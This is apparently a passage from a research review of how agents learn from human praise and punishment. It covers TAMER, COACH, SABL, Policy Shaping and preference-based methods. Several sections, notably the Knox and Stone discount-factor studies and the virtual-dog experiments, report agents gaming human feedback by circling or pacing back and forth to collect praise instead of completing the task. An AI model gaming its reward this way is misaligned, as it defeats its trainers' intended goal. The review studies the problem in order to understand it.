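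Loftin and colleagues also estimated that explicit feedback was wrong 8.5% of the time among volunteers and 3.4% of the time in the Mechanical Turk study with the dog and the robot. In Advise's terms, these trainers had a consistency of about 0.92 and 0.97, well above the 0.55 and 0.8 that Griffith and colleagues used in their simulations of imperfect trainers. But it is easy to judge whether a learner chose the correct edge of a screen, and harder tasks may produce more errors.

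### Praise as a signal

In the most extensive experiments, reported in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked whether people use praise as an incentive for the learner to collect or as a sign that an action is correct. Trainers taught virtual dogs on a nine-tile grid to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. If people meant praise as an incentive, they would avoid creating positive circuits, which are loops of moves that a dog could repeat to keep gaining more praise than punishment.

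In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single steps, each taken by a different dog, and 36 of the people gave feedback that a dog could exploit by walking in circles. On a scale from −1 to 1 per step, a six-step loop through the garden and back earned an average total of 1.20. People also did not think a dog would dislike such a loop, since 35 of the 39 said it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

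The trainers fell into two large groups. Fifteen praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as Policy Shaping and SABL assume. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so they probably understood it. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" as an intermediate lesson.

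None of the four readings describes this second pattern well. Praise for walking backwards counts as an error under Advise, but the same trainer will repeat it every time, so the agent becomes more certain that the backward step is optimal. A TAMER agent would learn to predict similar feedback for steps in both directions, so it would have little basis for preferring the step towards the house.

Because each dog took only one step, this experiment could not show whether feedback depends on past behaviour. Two further experiments used a single scripted dog that improved over time. In the longer one, 41 people watched the dog learn and then perform perfectly for seven days of game time. Praise for the correct steps along the path fell steadily but was still about 0.43 on the day after the perfect run.

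This result is a problem for both interpretations. If praise only marked an action as correct, it would have no reason to decline, and if it expressed an advantage, it would have reached zero once the dog's behaviour was perfect and steady. Fatigue might explain the decline. MacGlashan and colleagues accept that it could account for similar tapering in earlier studies, so they designed their experiment around the sign of the feedback.

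The experiments with scripted dogs also tested whether people can follow a learner's policy, as COACH requires. After each day, trainers rated the dog's ability, and in the shorter experiment their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true values. They were worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before, with a correlation of 0.44. (In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues gave 0.85 for the same 37 people.) The ability ratings matter more because an advantage depends on current behaviour. They show that people know enough to give policy-dependent feedback, though not that they use that knowledge.

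In the last set of experiments, 540 people trained agents that really learned. Some agents treated feedback as evidence of the target policy, much as SABL does, and others maximised its long-run sum. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but people were much more successful at teaching the first kind to enter the house. The reward-maximising agents often walked back and forth to collect praise, and trainers did not respond by praising the intermediate steps less. Every agent could learn the task from simulated trainers that gave a large reward at the house and punished backward steps.

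These results are strong evidence against treating feedback as ordinary reward, but not against TAMER. As Ho and colleagues explained in 2015, the two interpretations lead to different behaviour only if the learner takes future feedback into account, and a TAMER agent does not. The last experiments did not include TAMER or COACH.

People who receive feedback also seem to treat it as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless but communicative punishment to work as well as a harmful one.

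### Partial credit and preferences

Most of these tasks have a clear right answer at each step, but many failures are partial. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot during a card game and found that they gave different amounts of credit for the same failures. The researchers then extended each person's scoring habits to a full set of labels and trained a model on them in simulation. Some reasonable-seeming strategies produced significantly better models than others. Familiarity with machine learning or with the task made no significant difference.

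A 4 from a generous trainer may mean the same as a 2 from a strict one. This is a problem for any method that relies on the size of a score, especially if it pools scores from several trainers. One alternative is to show a person two short stretches of behaviour and ask which is better, so that nobody has to decide which scores count as praise.

Methods that learn from people's preferences between two stretches of behaviour usually assume that people prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later proposed, in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), that people instead prefer the stretch with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour.

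The two assumptions can lead to opposite predictions about which behaviour people prefer. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step and earns 10 for reaching the water. One robot starts ten steps away and takes three steps straight towards the water, for a total of −3. Another starts right beside the water, steps away, steps back and then reaches it, for a total of 7. The second robot has the higher total, but it wasted two steps, so its regret is 2. The first made no mistakes, so its regret is 0. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's preferences better than total reward did.

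Regret is related to COACH's advantage, but regret compares an action with the best one available, while advantage compares it with what the learner usually does. A detour therefore has the same regret however well the dog behaved before. The virtual-dog experiment suggests that live feedback does depend on earlier behaviour, but its participants were not asked to compare two stretches of behaviour, so both findings could be right.

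A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), examines what happens if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. Knox and colleagues argue that the algorithm then learns roughly how far each action falls short of the best one, and treats this as reward. They say it is simpler and more appropriate to choose the action with the highest learned value at each step, as a TAMER agent does with its predictions. They also apply this interpretation to the fine-tuning of large language models on human preferences.

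## Agents trained by real people

### Tetris and Mountain Car

In their 2009 experiments, Knox and Stone gave trainers two keys and told them nothing about how the agent learned. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, they did a third in which their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game.

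One of the earlier learners that Knox and Stone list cleared 5 lines by its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. The others cleared almost none by their third game. A variant that its developers rejected had reached about 42 lines by the third game, but its play collapsed by the fifth. Two methods that search directly for a good policy eventually cleared 348,895 and 586,103 lines a game, but they needed thousands of games to do so.

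None of these rival methods had a human trainer, so the comparison shows how much a person's knowledge of Tetris helps at the start. Another method that made sensible use of a trainer's key presses might have gained as much. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think the agent could get any better.

Nineteen people trained agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to reach the top. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, so by the time a trainer presses a key to respond to one action, the car has already taken another. TAMER therefore spreads the credit from each press over several recent actions. Knox and Stone assumed that a press refers to a single action, and that the trainer's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Each action's share of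 the credit is the probability that it was the one the trainer meant.

Suppose a press arrives just as a new action begins. The action that just ended started 0.15 seconds ago and gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The action before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago and gets 25% of the credit, because a quarter of the window falls in that span. The two actions before that get 37.5% each. TAMER compares the press with its prediction for this weighted mixture and corrects the model for all three actions at once. This was unnecessary in Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece a second.

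In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used the same kind of model but learned from the task's own reward. They tuned one version of Sarsa(λ) to do well over 3 episodes and another over 20. On average, TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and were about even with it after that. Results depended a good deal on the trainer. Agents with the best five trainers beat both versions, while those with the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

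### What happens when the agent looks ahead

All of these agents were myopic, so the results could not show whether a far-sighted agent would have made better use of the same feedback. Knox and Stone turned to that question in 2012, starting with how people use the two keys. They added up the feedback from 46 earlier trainers of Tetris and Mountain Car agents and found that 45 had given more praise than punishment, while the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given mostly praise.

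The researchers then used the predictions of the feedback models that TAMER had learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers as reward for a far-sighted algorithm. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. As the discount factor rose, the agents collected more predicted praise but did worse at the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents that used a discount factor of 1, and all five were going round in circles.

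These people had been training myopic agents, however, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone tested this by having 42 people train the robot that looks for water. Each person's agent used one of five discount factors during training. Success fell steadily as the factor rose. Agents with a factor of 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than those with 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. The experiment therefore supports low discount factors but does not show that 0 is best.

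The trainers did adapt. Everyone with a myopic agent gave more praise than punishment, whereas most of those with a factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer, whose agent used 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. It was rarely enough. In 35 of the 42 cases, the feedback model still contained at least one positive circuit, and this was true even for half of the trainers who had mostly punished. (Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), give the share with positive circuits as 66.7%, but in the original results that is the share of trainers who gave more praise than punishment.)

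### A task that never ends

The robot loses praise by reaching the goal only because the episode ends there. If it instead returns to the start and continues, walking directly to the goal can be worth more than circling. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99, circling was worth about 50 and the ten-step walk less than 10, but repeating the walk forever is worth about 100. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so a general habit of praising does no harm.

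In their 2013 paper, Knox and Stone tested this with VI-TAMER, which predicts feedback as TAMER does but then treats the predictions as reward and plans ahead. It has the map and updates the value of every cell about 40 times during each of the robot's steps. They analysed data from 107 trainers across the same five discount factors. This time, agents with factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well. The success rate was highest at 0.99, but not by a significant margin. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time a far-sighted agent had consistently learned from live human feedback.

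The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 seem to have learned where the water was as well as which way to turn. A myopic model cannot store that location. Knox and Stone tested the successfully trained agents with an obstacle on the best route. Nine of the 19 agents at 0.99 still found the water, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1 and none at 0 or 0.7. When they started the robot from each of ten cells away from the best route, 18 of the 19 agents at 0.99 reached the water every time. Agents with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the grid during training, which could explain some of the second result.

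VI-TAMER can update every cell because there are only 30. In a large task, an agent has to concentrate on the states near it, and Knox and Stone found that praise then discourages exploration even if the task never ends. When they changed VI-TAMER to plan outwards from the robot's current cell, the median number of steps before the robot first reached the water rose from 70 to 250. All values start at 0 and praise raises those of the cells the robot has visited, so unvisited cells look worse and the robot stays where it is.

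Poor planning can even help when the objective is wrong. Knox and Stone added a pit that, like the water, ended the episode. In this version, more agents with the limited planner than with the thorough one reached the water ten times (p = 0.04), probably because they were worse at finding positive circuits.

In 2014, Knox and Stone advised using myopic learning for current applications and pursuing far-sighted learning in research. TAMER's discount factor of 0 is therefore a way of coping with the feedback people give, not a claim that only the present matters. The 2009 argument for it was that trainers have already considered the future when they give feedback, and later experiments showed that their praise misleads an agent that sums it.

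### SABL and the numeric learners

Loftin and colleagues compared algorithms in the task where a virtual dog chases away rats. In their first study, 71 of 126 users finished training at least one dog. The researchers set SABL to ignore silence and tested it against two algorithms that average feedback as numbers, counting praise as +1 and punishment as −1. One, M−0, skips steps without feedback, as TAMER did in 2009. The other, M+0, counts silence as 0. SABL learned the right response to all 12 rat positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for M−0 and 19% for M+0.

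Treating feedback as evidence may not be the main reason for this result. When SABL ignores silence, it ranks actions by the number of times they were praised minus the number of times they were punished, as Advise does. If the trainer presses one key per action, an average of +1s and −1s is positive exactly when this difference is positive. All three learners would then keep an action that had earned more praise than punishment and drop one that had earned more punishment.

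SABL also uses only the last press after each action, so a trainer who hits the wrong key can correct it at once. M−0 and M+0 add up all the presses, though a numeric learner could adopt SABL's rule. Repeated punishment keeps lowering SABL's estimate of an action, while an average of −1s stays at −1. This helps SABL recover if the trainer has punished the right action by mistake and every action now has a bad record.

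The second study, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), tests one part of the reading more cleanly. Of its 43 users, 26 finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned the full task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Both algorithms treat praise and punishment the same way, so the main difference is that I-SABL infers what a trainer's silence means. SABL succeeded less than half as often as it had in the first study. Loftin and colleagues attribute its slower learning to the larger share of experienced dog trainers, who were more likely to focus on reward.

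In this task, the dog's choice doesn't affect where the next rat appears. A far-sighted learner would have nothing to plan for and no loop of rewarded actions to get stuck in, so neither study provides evidence about TAMER's myopia.

### Policy Shaping with human teachers

Griffith and colleagues had tested Policy Shaping only with a programmed trainer. For *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues recruited 26 volunteers to judge recorded games of Pac-Man on two boards. The game paused after each move so the teacher could press one key for a correct action or another for a bad one. An agent then played 1,000 games, learning from the score with the teacher's labels as a fixed guide. The algorithm treated each label as 70% likely to be right.

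For comparison, the researchers built an oracle from a policy that always won. It judged the same moves and approved only those that policy would have made. The table shows the agent's average score over the 1,000 games.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as good | 447 | 371 |
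| People told that silence would count as bad | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the oracle to do better than people. It did worse because it criticised moves from other winning strategies, while people approved of several good strategies. A trainer who accepts only one action in each state can therefore be worse than a person who makes mistakes. The paper's margins of error make the results look more certain than they are, because the researchers counted 30 learning runs based on the same teacher's labels as separate samples.

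The teachers were silent about 30% of the time. The agent did best when it counted silence as approval, both with teachers who had received no instruction about silence and with those who had been told that the agent would take it as criticism. Cederborg and colleagues found an explanation that doesn't assume people naturally mean silence as approval. The recorded games were better than random play, so a bias towards copying them helped whatever the teachers meant. Labelling every recorded move "good", without using any teacher's judgement, produced a better agent than labelling every move "bad".

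The study shows that Policy Shaping can use labels from real people, but no rival method learned from the same labels, so we can't tell whether its interpretation of feedback is better than another. The agent also received the game's score, and would eventually have learned to win without a teacher.

### COACH on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH and TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose one of five movements every 0.033 seconds. The trainer used a game controller to send +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes:

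- follow a pink ball;
- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near;
- back away from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far;
- go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder;
- go to the cylinder.

TAMER learned the first three but not the last two, which the trainer taught in stages. For the trips back and forth, the trainer first separately taught the robot how to behave around each object. TAMER lost some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. To teach the robot to go to the cylinder, the trainer lured it with the ball, then sent +4 to reinforce everything the robot had done on the way.

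That last failure is weak evidence about how to read feedback. In COACH, the credit from a +1 or −1 halves with about every 0.45 seconds further back in time, but the credit from a +4 takes nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reinforce the whole journey. TAMER spread its credit over actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier and had no equivalent of the +4. MacGlashan and colleagues themselves attribute the failure to TAMER's inability to reinforce a long history. A version of COACH without the +4's long trace would have been a fairer comparison.

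A separate demonstration bears more directly on the disagreement over what praise means. The trainer taught a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses of praise, and to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it with a single press, it moved forward. The rapid presses had taught TAMER to predict more than a single +1 for staying still, so the single press lowered that prediction below the one for moving. The same press would have made a COACH robot more likely to stay still.

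This problem follows from treating feedback as a score, so better tuning could make it rarer but not remove it. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed the case to bring the problem out, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary trainer would run into it. Their only trainer was also a co-author, who tapered praise and varied its strength with the size of the improvement, as COACH is designed for. The study shows that COACH works on a real robot with a skilled trainer, but not that people without this training would get the same results.

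### Neural networks and live ratings

Later projects extended these methods to agents that learn from images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) replaced TAMER's simple model with a deep neural network in *Deep TAMER*. After 15 minutes of feedback, their agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people did. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) did the same for COACH in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their agent learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. Both teams first trained part of the network to compress images, without any feedback, so their success is partly due to that step as well as to how they interpreted the trainer's feedback.

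*GUIDE* (2024), by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, returned to treating human ratings as reward to be added up over time, which TAMER had rejected. Trainers rate the agent continuously as it acts, and the agent maximises the long-run sum of these ratings and the task's own reward. A second model learns to imitate the trainer so that training can continue after the person leaves. In a study with 50 participants, ten minutes of feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% over the same kind of learner without a trainer. As in the Tetris experiment, this comparison measures the value of having a trainer. It also shows that adding up ratings need not be disastrous when the task supplies its own reward for success.

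Live ratings are inconsistent over time, so a 0.6 early in a session may not mean the same as a 0.6 later. Ji and Chen (2025) addressed this in *Pref-GUIDE* by turning the ratings into comparisons. The method compares two pieces of behaviour only if they occurred within the same short window, and it ignores pairs with nearly equal ratings. In three tasks, the resulting reward models trained better agents than models fitted to the raw scores. A version that combined many trainers' judgements beat expert-designed rewards.

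Pref-GUIDE changes how the agent interprets ratings without asking trainers for anything new, so it tests an interpretation of feedback more directly than most of the earlier comparisons did. Its success suggests that a trainer's ratings are more reliable when compared with one another over a short period than when treated as scores on a fixed scale. This would be true whether trainers compare each action with the agent's recent behaviour, as COACH assumes, or judge actions on their merits, as TAMER assumes, but become stricter or more tired during the session.
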